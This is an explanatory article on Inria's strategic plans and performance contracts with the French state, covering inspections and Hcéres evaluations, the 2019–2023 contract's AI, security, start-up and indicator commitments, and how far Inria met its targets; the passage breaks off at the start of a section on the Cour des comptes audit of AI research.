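# Inria's strategic plans and its performance contracts with the French state

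## What is Inria, and what does its contract with the state do?

Inria is France's national research institute for digital science and technology. The state founded it in 1967 under the Plan Calcul, a government computing programme, and the ministries for research and industry supervise it jointly. Its missions, set by decree, include basic and applied research in computer science, automatic control and applied mathematics, transferring results to companies, and supporting public policy by providing expertise to public authorities. Every five years or so, Inria and the state sign a contract that sets the institute's priorities and the indicators for tracking them. For most of its history this was a *contrat d'objectifs et de performance* (COP), or contract of objectives and performance. The newer form, the COMP, adds *moyens* (resources) to the name.

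The latest full count of Inria's size comes from the *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024) by Hcéres, the public authority that evaluates French research bodies and universities through committees of outside experts. At the end of 2022, 4,742 people worked on Inria's missions, 2,805 of them on its own payroll and 1,937 on the payrolls of partners. Inria's own payroll had grown by about 17% since the end of 2017. It had nine research centres and spent €260 million in 2022.

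Inria's research is done in project teams, usually of 10 to 20 researchers and engineers, who pursue one research project with a good deal of scientific and managerial freedom. A team starts with a four-year term. An international committee then reviews it alongside the other teams in its field, and Inria renews or closes it. No team may last longer than twelve years. Inria had 220 teams at the end of 2022, most of them shared with a university, another research body such as the CNRS (France's large multidisciplinary research organisation) or, in a few cases, a company. When a company pays for a shared team's work, the money may go into a partner's accounts, so Inria's own figures leave out part of what its teams earn.

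### How a contract comes about

The cycle starts with an evaluation. Inria writes a self-evaluation, and the ministries tell Hcéres which questions they want its experts to examine. The experts then visit Inria, and for Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2019) they held 43 interviews over three days in March of that year. They publish recommendations, Inria's head replies, and the recommendations inform the next contract.

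In principle, the ministries and the institute negotiate the contract. The best evidence on what happens in practice is *La direction générale de l'enseignement supérieur et de l'insertion professionnelle* (2025), an audit of the research ministry's two main directorates by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. The auditors found that the research bodies largely write the contract documents. These bodies have more specialised staff than the ministry and are closer to the laboratories. The strategic decisions are made through political arbitration.

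Inria's board debates and adopts the contract. The chief executive chairs the board, which includes elected staff, appointed outsiders and representatives of the state. The ministries then sign the contract, sometimes late. The CNRS's 2024–2028 contract, for example, was signed in March 2025. Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues (2018) found in *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)* that Inria's 2011–2014 contract was never formally signed. Management still treated it as binding and reported on it to the board.

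Once a contract is running, the board receives a table of indicators and a yearly activity report. The research ministry holds quarterly management meetings with the bodies it supervises and settles their funding in an annual budget discussion.

There is little sign that the state can directly penalise Inria for missing a target. When the Hcéres committee found Inria well short of a headline target in 2019, it mentioned no penalty. The state's main powers over Inria lie outside the contract. It appoints the chief executive, sets that person's objectives and variable pay, holds seats on the board and decides the annual subsidy. By contrast, universities' three-year contracts (COMPs) made 20% of the contract money depend on meeting targets in the last year, according to Snesup (2026), a union of higher-education staff.

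### From COP to COMP, and what critics say

French public bodies have signed performance contracts (COPs) with the state since the 1990s. Since 2023 the research ministry has signed COMPs, which also cover money and staffing and are meant to commit the state too. In 2022 Antoine Petit, who heads the CNRS, had asked for a contract that would bind both signatories and be based on a multi-year view of the budget. When he signed the new contract in 2025, he called it "a first step", which suggests that the multi-year view was still missing.

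The Cour des comptes, France's audit court, did not directly assess research bodies' contracts as a steering tool. Its report, finalised on 6 October 2025, only lists Inria's 2024–2028 COMP among the contracts in force. But the court criticised the ministry's supervision of research bodies as formal, and thought that supervision in general added little for the effort it takes. A ministry that knows less than the institute, and lets the institute draft the contract, is badly placed to hold it to demanding commitments. The court quotes a reply from the director general for research and innovation, but it doesn't address this problem. It concerns programme agencies, through which the state has research bodies plan and coordinate national research in their fields (Inria runs the one for digital science). The director general wanted the ministry to guarantee the agencies' strategic direction,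 approve their roadmaps and introduce impact indicators.

Criticism of the universities' contracts is more direct. The auditors found that subsidies were not linked to performance indicators or to the path agreed in the contract. They supported a plan to extend COMPs to the whole subsidy, but doubted that regional education authorities could negotiate fairly without a model for allocating money. A report from the 2024–2025 session of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, called the COMP a good idea launched in haste and described the experience since 2023 as unsatisfactory. A later Sénat budget report found that the evaluation of the 2023–2025 contracts had exposed weaknesses in the scheme. Snesup says the ministry told universities to draw up their budgets without counting on the COMP money.

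Only some of this applies to Inria. The Sénat found that the central ministry set universities' targets, objectives and funding. Research institutes write their own contracts, so the more likely problem is that the terms suit the institute.

### Two kinds of document

Inria also writes its own strategic plans, which set out the direction it wants to take. They are easy to confuse with the contracts, which are agreements with the ministries and include indicators.

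| Years | Document | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | Inria's plan | More detail on transfer than the plan after it |
| 2011–2014 | Contract | No formal signature |
| 2013–2017 | Inria's plan | Two pages on transfer strategy |
| 2015–2019 | Contract | 27 indicators |
| 2018–2022 | Inria's plan (the Scientific Strategic Plan) | Science only |
| 2019–2023 | Contract | Overlaps its predecessor by a year |
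| 2024–2028 | Contract | Inria's first COMP |

Inria's strategy is spread over documents with different timetables, and in 2019 Hcéres questioned whether anyone could properly follow it up.

### The 2018 inspection of technology transfer

Five state inspectors took the closest look at how the plan and contract worked together. Michel Lartail and Christian Margaria belonged to the economy ministry's general council for industry, energy and technology, and Sacha Kallenbach, Émilie-Pauline Gallié and Rémy Gicquel came from the inspectorate for education and research. Ministers commissioned the audit in September 2016. The inspectors visited all eight of Inria's centres in the summer of 2017 and reported in March 2018. The report is public because of a public-records request.

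Transfer was supposed to be central to the 2013–2017 plan, but Lartail and colleagues found little substance behind this strong message. The two pages on transfer strategy mixed past actions with general ones in which Inria's role was unclear. Inria then did not carry through several of the big schemes. The state stopped CVSTENE, a consortium for commercialising digital research that Inria had helped to design. Another body took over a programme for software companies. Open Inria, which was to offer mature technologies to a wide public, never started. The inspectors objected that nobody had explained to the board why projects were dropped, though they did not object to dropping them.

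The 2015–2019 contract followed the plan closely and, in their view, did not allow real steering of transfer. Its main transfer targets were these:

- ten start-ups a year on average, against about five before;
- 40% more income from research contracts with companies over the period;
- 35% more income from intellectual property than in 2015;
- five new joint laboratories a year with small companies, against two before.

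Some of these targets were less demanding than they look. Income from intellectual property had fallen by 22% in 2015, so a 35% rise from there would have left it only about 5% above its 2014 level. Other targets conflicted, since Inria had to earn more from companies and keep up its subsidised collaborative projects, yet hold its own income to between 20 and 25% of total resources. The separate agreement that renewed its Carnot label (a state label for public research institutes that work with business) also committed it to doubling its contract income. Many of the performance contract's transfer objectives, such as raising researchers' awareness of entrepreneurship, had no indicator.

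The results were modest. Income from research contracts with companies rose 15%, from €5.0 million in 2012 to €5.8 million in 2016, and came to about 2.5% of Inria's budget. Roughly a tenth of the project teams brought in more than half of this income. Eighteen of the 230 client companies had signed three or more contracts in five years. Inria earned the least of the eight Carnot institutes that the inspectors compared.

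Inria's data were a bigger problem than its results. It supplied successive versions of its figures without explaining the differences in method, and growth in contract income ranged from 11% to 44% depending on the source, so nobody could say with confidence whether Inria was on course for a 40% rise. The inspectors also complained that management had engaged little with the audit.

The inspectors put part of the blame on Inria's board members, who had let indicators pass without real discussion, and singled out the ministries for passivity. In the first of their ten recommendations, they asked the ministries to negotiate a contract with relevant, measurable indicators and to review the more qualitative objectives at formal checkpoints. They also asked for more senior state representatives on the board. Another recommendation was to count technology transfer in promotions, since careers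 were probably the root of the problem. Inria hired researchers purely on scientific excellence and promoted them mainly on it, while work with companies could slow down their publications.

François Sillion, then Inria's chief executive, supplied formal observations, which the inspectors appended. In the report itself, they also relay management's defence of the ceiling on Inria's own income as a way to keep control of its scientific direction. The inspectors answered that Inserm, the national medical research institute, earned more than 30% of its resources without losing such control. On the Carnot comparison, Inria pointed out that partners may manage some of its teams' contracts. That is a fair point given how project teams work, and the inspectors accepted that sharing teams hides part of the activity. But it would not explain why so few teams accounted for most of the income that Inria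 did book.

The sharpest disagreement was over the Scientific Strategic Plan that Inria was then preparing. Inria meant to leave transfer out of it. Management argued that a plan should set scientific directions and that the contract would cover transfer anyway. Other French research bodies had done the same. Lartail and colleagues feared that teams would take the omission to mean that transfer was secondary, and that a handful of people would write the transfer strategy without the scientists. By then it was too late to change the plan, so they recommended a separate exercise on transfer involving the whole staff.

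### The 2019 evaluation

A year later the Hcéres committee, led by the physical chemist Didier Roux, a former research director of the industrial group Saint-Gobain, reviewed the whole institute's work from 2013 to 2017. Its assessment was much more favourable. The committee praised the science and the project-team model, and concluded that Inria had met practically all the objectives of its 2015–2019 contract.

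That is hard to reconcile with the committee's own figures on transfer. It reported €8.61 million in contracts with companies in 2017, up 9% over the period. This was far short of the 40% target, which Inria had two more years to reach. The inspectors gave a much lower figure for 2016, €5.8 million, possibly because they had spread each contract over its duration. It is still unclear from the two reports how much companies were paying Inria.

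Inria backed about ten start-up projects a year, and nearly all of them became companies. The committee took this as a sign of excessive caution. Because Inria and its partners had some 1,400 researchers and 1,200 doctoral students, it thought Inria should back many more projects and accept that more would fail. The inspectors had faulted Inria for not sending its founders to the SATTs, regional companies that the state had set up to commercialise public research. The committee disagreed, and thought Inria was right to keep this work in-house, close to the teams.

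Of the committee's 16 recommendations, these bear most directly on transfer, start-ups and risk:

- take more scientific risk, both in exploratory projects and in the choice of new project teams;
- concentrate management and resources on fewer teams;
- reward industrial collaboration, including with money;
- encourage researchers to move to and from industry;
- substantially increase industrial partnerships, with more joint teams or laboratories with large companies and specific help for smaller technology firms;
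- expand the start-up programme, open it to partners' projects and select less strictly;
- use continuing education to get closer to industry.

The committee also called for more focus in the Scientific Strategic Plan. It found that the plan covered almost every conceivable topic and doubted that Inria could have a strong impact on so many. A new management team, which had arrived a few months before the visit, intended to choose among these topics, and the committee welcomed this. Inria drew on the committee's recommendations for its 2019–2023 contract. In 2024 Hcéres marked the recommendation to have fewer teams as carried out, although the number of teams had risen from 184 to 220.

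## What did the 2019–2023 contract ask of Inria on AI, security and technology transfer?

Inria and the state signed the 2019–2023 contract on 18 February 2020, more than a year into its term. Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, and Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, signed for the government. Two of the contract's milestones were due within six weeks of the signing, and seven more by the end of June.

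Inria's *Objectives and performance contract 2019-2023* marks the end of a long period of expansion and makes impact the new priority. Its overall aim is for France to lead in digital science, technology and industry, as part of a wider European effort. Inria was also to help secure the country's strategic autonomy and digital sovereignty. At a parliamentary hearing in March 2021, Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, described sovereignty as the ability to control the framework in which digital society develops, including its values and technical standards (Assemblée nationale, *Audition ouverte à la presse, de M. Bruno Sportisse*, 2021). Hcéres (2024) later called the contract's new direction a major strategic reorientation.

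The contract has four priorities: scientific excellence, economic impact, a more efficient organisation and support for public policy. Much of its content on AI and defence comes under public policy. Inria and the ministries agreed to review progress every year and could add milestones.

A separate part of the contract covers universities. The state wanted French universities to become research institutions of international standing, and Inria agreed that its centres would serve them. Each centre would become the "Inria Centre" of its university, and the centre's director would join the university's executive board. The university could count Inria's local output, such as European research grants and start-ups, as its own. In return, universities and other partners would let Inria manage the joint project teams, including their money. This might also ease a problem Lartail and colleagues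 met in 2018, when contracts run by partners were missing from Inria's figures. Université Côte d'Azur (2021) was among those that accepted, and its board approved a new centre under the joint name.

### AI

The contract lists five scientific themes as priorities:

- digital security;
- "responsible AI", from algorithms and data-processing chains to software certification;
- the links between AI and high-performance computing, including software for the next generation of supercomputers;
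- quantum information and algorithms;
- applications in major sectors, such as personalised medicine, precision agriculture, energy and lifelong learning.

Responsible AI gets only that one line as a research subject. For more detail, the contract refers readers to the 2018 Scientific Strategic Plan.

Sportisse gave a fuller account in 2021, though he called it trustworthy AI. At an Assemblée nationale hearing, the chair, deputy Philippe Latombe, asked whether health algorithms should go through an approval process like that for medicines. Sportisse replied that trustworthy AI meant certified, proven and validated algorithms. He said certification had to cover the whole processing chain, not just the algorithm, because an algorithm learns from data and changes with them. He also wanted trusted third parties to vouch for the results, within a framework of standards and law, but warned that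 rigid rules could stop innovation before it started.

Inria's biggest AI task in the contract was to coordinate the research part of the national AI plan, a role the government had given it in 2018. Inria was to help draw up calls for projects, link up a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes (the 3IAs) and support international initiatives. It would also help set policy on computing power for AI and take part in discussions of AI ethics.

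This created a potential conflict of interest, because Inria's own teams stood to gain from calls that it helped to draft, and it coordinated one of the network's institutes, PRAIRIE in Paris. The contract's solution was to make coordination a separate activity from Inria's own research, still within Inria but in close contact with the research and economy ministries. The contract provides no further safeguard, such as a separate budget or an outside board. It also required Inria to keep the coordination work consistent with its own policies, which is hard to reconcile with keeping that work separate from its research.

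Two other commitments come closer to oversight of AI. Inria promised to give a more prominent role to TransAlgo, its platform for work on the transparency of algorithms. According to Orange, the telecoms company, the Inria research director Nozha Boujemaa was using the platform to explore how algorithms might help to oversee other algorithms. Inria also promised to set up an "operational follow-up" on controlling algorithms with the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's business department, which was working on digital regulation. By 2021 Sportisse was citing RegalIA, a pilot with the same department to support the regulation of online platforms.

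The other commitment, subject to a final agreement, was to run an international centre of expertise for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The contract does not specify what the centre would study.

Inria was also to sign a partnership with German researchers in the second half of 2020, above all with DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The partnership was part of a joint French and German strategy on AI, and Sportisse's reasons for it concerned sovereignty more than safety. He wanted the partners to agree on a roadmap for critical software, including the toolkits that developers use to build AI. Two of the main toolkits are open source, but Facebook plays a key role in PyTorch and Google in TensorFlow. In his view, whoever controls a toolkit can steer the developers, training courses and companies that grow up around it. Inria had developed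 its own toolkit, scikit-learn, and he thought France had to keep supporting it.

Only a little of this work resembles AI safety research. Certification comes closest. Several Inria centres planned related research, often using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its specification requires. The Nancy centre wanted to make software as solid as mathematics, and the Grenoble, Saclay and Côte d'Azur centres all made software reliability a priority. But this research mostly deals with programs that people write and whose intended behaviour they can specify. It is much harder to state precisely what a large trained model should do, let alone prove that it will do it.

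Most of the contract's AI commitments concern building up French research and getting the results into use. It contains nothing on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, on dangerous capabilities, or on keeping control of highly capable systems. This is unsurprising, since it was written three years before ChatGPT.

### Security and defence

The contract covers security in more detail than responsible AI. As a scientific theme, security includes post-quantum cryptography (encryption that should withstand attacks by quantum computers), formal methods for security and privacy, intrusion detection and the programming of connected devices.

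Inria also agreed to make partnerships in security and defence a strategic priority, on grounds of national sovereignty. It would seek closer ties with the defence procurement agency (DGA), the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and the defence innovation agency. It could offer them all of its usual tools, including joint project teams. By March 2021, Sportisse and the head of ANSSI had announced the launch of such teams. Inria also had a defence mission, Inria Défense, to work with the armed forces ministry.

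Rennes and Paris had the leading roles. In Rennes, where the DGA has a large presence, Inria planned a cybersecurity centre with several partners. It would combine research, teaching and innovation for civilian and military purposes. The Paris centre was to become a national reference for software and data security in partnership with ANSSI, train specialists with Sorbonne University, and work with companies such as Thales. The contract describes the Paris centre's skills in data security as "probably unique in France and even in the world" but offers no evidence.

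Almost all of the contract's security content is about protecting computer systems and data. The contract links AI to defence mainly at Saclay, where defence was to be one of the key sectors for DATAIA, an institute for data science and AI. It does not separately mention attacks on AI models.

### Start-ups and French industry

Under its previous contract, Inria was supposed to earn much more from companies. The 2019–2023 contract puts start-ups first, on the grounds that research software changes a great deal once it leaves the laboratory and that it takes skilled people to make those changes. A start-up keeps the technology and these people together while they find out what users need, how to sell the product and who will fund it. It can also outlive the project team it came from.

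Lartail and colleagues had already supported start-ups in 2018, for a different reason. French companies could not always absorb research as advanced as Inria's, and large groups were increasingly leaving start-ups to launch innovations and then buying them.

Inria wanted to avoid selling services. In the contract, it called this a trap, because private firms could do such work and Inria did not want to become an institute for incremental research. The inspectors agreed that selling services was not Inria's role and noted that researchers generally avoided work of no scientific interest. Inria gave up little revenue by this choice, since services were bringing in less than €550,000.

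Inria Startup Studio was to help founders at every stage. Inria would first attract people with an interest in business, partly by persuading engineering students to do a PhD before starting a company. It would then train them, help them design their projects and put them in touch with investors, including the public investment bank Bpifrance, with which Inria had signed an agreement in July 2019. The studio would build on the expertise of IT-Translation, an Inria subsidiary that supported founders on condition that it could take shares in their companies.

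The studio was mainly for PhD students, postdocs, engineers and entrepreneurs spending time at Inria. Academic partners could use it too, as part of Inria's policy on universities. By the end of March 2020, Inria was to have the studio running at all its sites and show its board how the scheme could become financially sustainable.

For established companies, the main criterion was where they employed people. Inria would seek long-term agreements first with major French industrial groups, then with other companies that had a record of creating jobs in France and elsewhere in Europe. These agreements were meant to revive the French and European industrial base in digital technology. Nearly a third of Inria's regular clients had been foreign, and the inspectors had asked what place France wanted to give such companies. The contract was fairly flexible on this point, since a foreign group with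 a large workforce in France could still qualify.

These agreements would be based on shared research roadmaps and could include joint project teams or start-up incubators. Inria would also design most of its large national projects with companies. This would give researchers full-scale problems to work on and access to data. With smaller firms, Inria preferred joint laboratories to paid services.

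The contract applies its jobs test to industrial partners but has no equivalent for the companies that buy Inria's start-ups. If large groups buy successful start-ups, some of the buyers will be foreign, and they may move jobs and technology out of France.

Inria also promised to change how it judged researchers' careers, which the inspectors had named as one of several reasons for its weak technology transfer. Researchers seeking promotion would begin their applications by stating where they had contributed most. The evaluation committee would then give more weight to start-ups, industrial partnerships, software and public-policy work.

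### Indicators and milestones

The contract has 24 indicators in six groups. Thirteen have a numerical target, and Inria only had to track the other eleven, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Des indicateurs pour piloter les transformations et la performance collective d'Inria*.

| Group | Indicators | With a target | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific impact | 6 | 2 | Time taken to create a project team; European Research Council grants |
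| Economic impact | 5 | 3 | Joint teams with companies; start-up projects |
| Organisation | 4 | 2 | Women leading project teams; carbon footprint |
| Societal impact | 3 | 2 | School pupils reached; public awareness of Inria |
| University sites | 4 | 2 | Joint teams under Inria's management; joint recruitment |
| Funding | 2 | 2 | European funding; donations to Inria's foundation |

The inspectors had asked for relevant, measurable indicators, and the new set only partly meets that request. The column for calculation methods in the annex's summary table is empty. Inria and the ministries were to settle the definitions later, in a separate document. Even the starting values are uncertain. The contract gives 18 months as the time it took to create a project team, while the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche put the figure at 22 months.

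The inspectors had suggested counting the start-up jobs that still existed after five years. The contract mentions companies founded and jobs created, but its target covers only the number of projects the studio supports. It also sets separate start-up targets for Inria's eleven geographical areas, which add up to about a third more than the national target.

The 2019–2023 contract dropped the indicators for income from research contracts with companies and from intellectual property. The inspectors had found Inria's figures on contract income unreliable, but the contract removed the indicator instead of fixing the figures. The board would no longer have an agreed measure of whether companies were paying more for Inria's research.

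The contract also has 34 numbered milestones alongside its indicators. Fourteen concern science, four economic impact, seven organisation, six public policy and three university sites. About half mainly require Inria to present a plan, policy or report to the board. Under milestone 5, Inria had to present a policy on computing resources, including those for AI, in the first quarter of 2020. Under milestone 31, it had to present an action plan for its security and defence partnerships in the second half of that year. Inria could meet these two milestones without buying processors or setting up joint teams.

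Other milestones require more, such as signing the German partnership or opening the studio at every site. Only the Global Partnership on AI centre and the TransAlgo follow-up, the two milestones closest to trustworthy AI, have no date in the annex.

Milestone 1 required Inria to define the contents of a yearly "qualitative" report on its scientific impact. Inria's own evaluation committee objected that all the examples in the contract, such as publications and grants, were quantitative (Brotcorne, Canteaut and colleagues, 2020, *Indicateurs de suivi de l'activité scientifique de l'Inria*). Management had told the committee that it wanted values it could compare from one year to the next rather than a selection of highlights.

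The committee accepted that numbers could support a written argument, but warned that counting papers discourages difficult and risky research, which Inria had just promised to encourage. A fixed list of leading conferences could also distort a field. Brotcorne and colleagues pointed out that in cryptography, the CORE ranking places the main theory conference above the main conferences on symmetric and public-key encryption. Specialists regard each of these conferences as the reference for its own area.

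None of the 24 indicators measures trustworthy AI or security. The annual report could cover both, but mainly through publications, grants and prizes. Three indicators in the annex cover Inria's contribution to public policy, the priority that includes the national AI plan, TransAlgo and the defence partnerships. They count visitors to joint activities with science museums, school pupils who hear a talk by a member of an Inria team, and people who recognise Inria's name.

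## Did Inria meet the 2019–2023 contract, and what did outsiders say?

By the end of 2022, a year before the contract ended, Inria was behind on nearly every numerical target that can be checked. Outside experts who reviewed Inria for Hcéres still called its record "remarkable", basing that judgement mainly on what it had set up and reorganised.

The committee had nine members, four of them based abroad, according to Hcéres' press release *Publication du rapport d'évaluation d'Inria*, issued with the report on 7 March 2024. The chair was Jean Chambaz, a medical biochemist who had been president of Sorbonne Université until 2021. The other members included computer scientists from New York University and Concordia University in Canada, a cybersecurity researcher, an economist and the deputy director of a start-up incubator.

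The committee reviewed the years 2018 to 2022 and paid particular attention to the contract. Inria supplied a 70-page self-evaluation with 170 annexes, and a department of Hcéres analysed its publications. In October 2023 the committee held 47 interviews over three days, with ministries, companies, universities, other research bodies and Inria staff. Inria could point out factual errors before publication, and Hcéres printed the chief executive's observations at the end of the report. The chief executive had begun a second term by the time of the interviews.

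### Targets and results

The table below compares Inria's results with its targets, which the committee did not do. The targets come from the contract Inria signed, and the results come from various chapters and footnotes of the Hcéres report. Most of the results figures originally came from Inria.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a project team | 4 months by 2020 | 9 months, down from 17 |
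| Exploratory projects, relative to the number of teams | 10% in 2020 | 16 to 20 started each year, or 7–9% of 220 teams |
| Project teams shared with companies | 10% by 2023 | 6 of 220 teams, or just under 3% |
| Large national projects built with companies | 50% of 25 projects, 2019–2023 | 5 of 18 projects, 2018–2022 |
| Start-up projects supported | 100 a year by 2023 | 103 in all, September 2019 to December 2022 |
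| Women leading project teams | 30% by 2023 | Far below the target; no figure given |
| Employees with disabilities | 6% by 2023 | 3.5% in 2022, up from 1.9% in 2018 |
| European funding, excluding European Research Council grants | €15 million in 2023 | €13.4 million in 2022, up from €6.8 million in 2018 |
| Agreements to create university Inria Centres | 6 by mid-2021 | Inria signed them between July 2021 and the end of 2022 |

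Five other indicators had targets, but the committee gave no comparable results for them. For open-source software, for example, the contract set a target of ten programs with a global impact. The committee used a different criterion, mentioning seven programs, including scikit-learn, with a major impact in their own fields.

Inria roughly halved the time it took to create a project team, from 17 months to nine by the committee's count, but nine months is still more than twice the target. The contract and the ministry give starting figures that differ from the committee's. The contract had suggested that Inria might skip the prior evaluation of new teams to save time, but the committee warned Inria to protect the quality of the process.

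Inria came closer to its target for exploratory projects. These are small projects that pursue risky ideas. Inria selects them from a five-page proposal and supports them with, say, a PhD student, a postdoc or some equipment. It had only two or three in 2018. Whether it later reached the 10% target depends on which projects count. Under the contract's annex, only projects started during the year count, and Inria falls slightly short if that number is divided by its 220 teams in 2022. It may have reached 10% in 2020 if it had fewer teams then. The main text of the contract doesn't limit the count to new projects, and on that reading Inria could have passed the target easily. Nobody evaluates these projects once they end, so there is little evidence on whether the risks were worth taking.

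Inria had six joint project teams with companies, well short of its target. The contract's wording, "10% of joint project teams with companies", could refer to all teams or only to those with an outside partner. Most teams have such a partner, so six would miss the target either way. However, Inria had started from zero with an entirely new kind of team. Most of the six were with large groups, and smaller firms were still little involved.

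The large national projects, called *Défis* (challenges), last four years and tackle problems too big for one team, with an average of €1 million each. One with the cloud company OVH concerned the environmental design of cloud computing, and another with the French postal group La Poste concerned federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay with their various owners. To reach 25 projects, Inria would have had to launch seven more in 2023. Even if all seven had involved companies, the share of projects with companies would have been 48%. That figure is only a rough guide, because the committee's count starts in 2018, a year before the contract's.

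Inria backed 103 start-up projects in 40 months, or about 31 a year, three times its earlier rate of about ten. It would have had to triple the rate again to reach 100 in 2023. Money was one obstacle. Inria Startup Studio, which pays founders for a year and employs a team to find and help them, had not raised enough to expand. Hcéres doubted that the studio could last without suitable funding. The contract had set a deadline of March 2020 for a financing plan.

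Results on equality were mixed. Inria nearly doubled the share of its employees with disabilities, but the share remained well below 6%. Women made up 40% of permanent staff in 2019 and 39% in 2021, and a third of project teams had no women among their permanent members. The committee accepted that few women enter the field but did not think this fully explained the figures. It wanted the next contract to include an action plan with intermediate goals.

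Inria had trouble tracking its own results. It had promised in the contract to build a data system for running the institute, but put this off until it had installed new finance and human resources software in 2022. In its self-evaluation, Inria referred to the "low availability" of an up-to-date dashboard, a phrase the committee called a euphemism. Lartail and colleagues had complained about unreliable figures in 2018, and five years later Inria still lacked the tools to produce good ones quickly.

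### Results outside the targets

Inria's worst scientific result was on an indicator that had no target. Its teams won 27 European Research Council grants between 2014 and 2017 but only 16 between 2018 and 2022, which is less than half as many per year. They applied less often (117 times, against 147 in the earlier and shorter period), and their success rate fell from about 18% to 14%. Inria's 2019 action plan had not yet reversed the decline. France as a whole was also doing worse in these fields, so the decline may not be entirely due to Inria. Inria was still Europe's largest recipient of the council's digital-science grants since the scheme began in 2007.

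Inria did better on other scientific measures. According to an in-house publication analysis by Hcéres, Inria's papers in computer science and AI were cited about 10% more than the world average for 2017–2020. That put Inria ahead of the CNRS and the CEA (the French atomic and alternative energies commission), but papers from Stanford, Oxford and MIT were cited at more than twice the world average. Inria also hired 182 permanent early-career researchers in 2018–2022, up from 99 in the previous five years.

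Inria had signed 16 strategic agreements with French companies since 2019. The committee saw this as evidence that Inria's turn towards French industry was working, but it did not report what the companies paid or what the agreements produced. It asked Inria to better measure the social and economic effects of its innovation policy.

Inria's support for public policy grew quickly. In April 2020 the prime minister asked Inria to lead the development of StopCovid, France's contact-tracing app, which the government later deployed as TousAntiCovid. Inria also set up LaborIA with the labour ministry to study AI at work.

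RegalIA, the pilot on regulating algorithms that began in 2019, is the part of this work closest to AI oversight. Regulators usually cannot look inside the algorithms of large platforms, so RegalIA's researchers were developing tools to detect bias or unfair treatment without that access. The project also advised public bodies, including PEReN, the economy ministry's centre of expertise on digital regulation, and helped spread knowledge about auditing. This fits the contract's promise of a follow-up to TransAlgo. Hcéres praised the project as a response to a real need, but did not name any platform the project had audited or any fault it had found.

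### The committee's verdict

Inria's management had promised that the contract would guide its work rather than be a formality. The committee agreed that it had, citing the new programmes, the extra researchers, the stronger central administration and the agreements with universities. Many of these changes were unfinished, and people at Inria repeatedly told the committee that they were "in the middle of the ford", meaning halfway across a river. The committee accepted this for slow work such as new information systems, but thought that Inria could already measure some early effects and adjust.

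It made ten recommendations to Inria and the state. The first was to continue the same strategy in the next contract and to update the decree that defines Inria's missions. Others were for a stronger European strategy, clearer internal governance and better information systems.

The committee's most serious warning was that Inria's finances were not sustainable. Much of the expansion had relied on temporary money from national investment programmes and on reserves built up by the end of the Covid crisis, much of which Inria had since spent. In the initial budget for 2023, the payroll for posts under the state's staffing ceiling took up nearly 90% of the state subsidy. Building projects still needed funding, and Inria had not yet costed its new information systems. Hcéres wanted the state to make a multi-year commitment in the next contract. It also asked Inria to prepare several budget scenarios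 and to reconsider some initiatives if the money did not come.

**Social sciences.** The committee thought France was late in studying the social, legal, economic and geopolitical sides of digital technology together with the technical side, and it urged Inria to bring in social scientists faster. Its report is inconsistent about what Inria had done so far. In the summary, the committee credits Inria with creating the first project teams that include social scientists, but in the chapter on science it describes the results as modest because no team had been created "on this model". The second statement may refer only to Inria's scheme for hosting visiting academics, but the numbers were small either way.

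**Public-policy support.** Ministries praised Inria's speed and neutrality, and the committee expected them to ask for more. But ministries did not always pay for the work, which could require skills outside Inria's field. The committee therefore wanted a clear financial framework and a way of choosing between requests. It also wanted Inria to help design policies from the start, especially on generative AI. It argued that large American technology companies can steer academic research as well as do their own. Public laboratories cannot match the investment needed for work on very large models, so these companies can promote the research directions most likely to strengthen their economic power. If regulators wait for the technology to settle, the companies may already have shaped the regulators' options.

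Since 2018 Inria had favoured French industry over close collaboration with Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. It still let individual researchers work with them, and one of its research directors, who divided her time between Inria and Google, had recently won the Körber prize for European science. The committee supported the French focus but asked Inria to think through its relations with companies that attract so much talent and so strongly influence the field's direction. Closer ties would mean working with some of the firms whose algorithms RegalIA was meant to examine, and the committee did not discuss how Inria should handle that conflict.

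**Ethics.** Inria has had an internal committee on legal and ethical risks since 2011, and project teams consulted it on ethics 52 times in 2022, up from 22 in 2018. The Hcéres experts found the system active and well organised, but were surprised that Inria described its purpose as bringing the institute into compliance. They thought an institute like Inria should also help work out what the rules ought to be, particularly as AI raised new questions. Inria's self-evaluation had little on this, and no information on how the institute detected and handled research misconduct, although Inria had promised a transparent procedure in the contract.

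### The dispute with the CNRS

The universities and research bodies the committee met, except the CNRS, agreed that Inria had helped bring French digital research together. The CNRS representatives had reservations about how Inria ran national programmes and complained that Inria's agreements with universities had disrupted coordination in joint laboratories.

Inria and the CNRS overlap a great deal. The CNRS has its own institutes for computer science and mathematics, with roughly as many researchers as Inria in the fields they share. Many project teams work inside laboratories that the CNRS runs with universities, so a researcher can belong to a laboratory and an Inria team at once. Both institutions may also count the same paper as their own. The 2019–2023 contract made friction more likely, because Inria wanted to manage at least 90% of its joint teams with universities and engineering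 schools. It also wanted partners' researchers to give these teams a substantial share of their research time, and suggested at least half.

Inria's self-evaluation presented the relationship as a partnership and cited a 2022 framework agreement meant to make it run more smoothly. The committee heard that this agreement was in difficulty and that the new university centres had caused tensions, some sharp.

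Hcéres largely took Inria's side in its dispute with the CNRS. In its self-evaluation, the CNRS had defined its purpose as basic research and proposed "positioning thematic research organisations on more applicative niches". The committee called this claim to basic research hegemonic. It said that every research body, including the CNRS, works on everything from basic science to applications, and it asked the state to clarify the matter. It warned that Inria's strategy would be in danger if the dispute continued.

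This answers the CNRS's broader ambitions well, but it answers the complaint about joint laboratories less well. The committee reported that complaint without examining it in detail. The university presidents the committee met all praised Inria, but they were also the policy's main beneficiaries. Chambaz had himself led one of the universities that the Paris centre serves.

### The audit of AI research

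In April 2023, the Cour des comptes had looked at a different part of Inria's work when it reviewed the research and higher-education side of the national AI strategy. The government had launched the strategy in 2018 with an initial €1,527 million of public money for 2018–2022, according to *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from SCAI, Sorbonne Université's AI centre.

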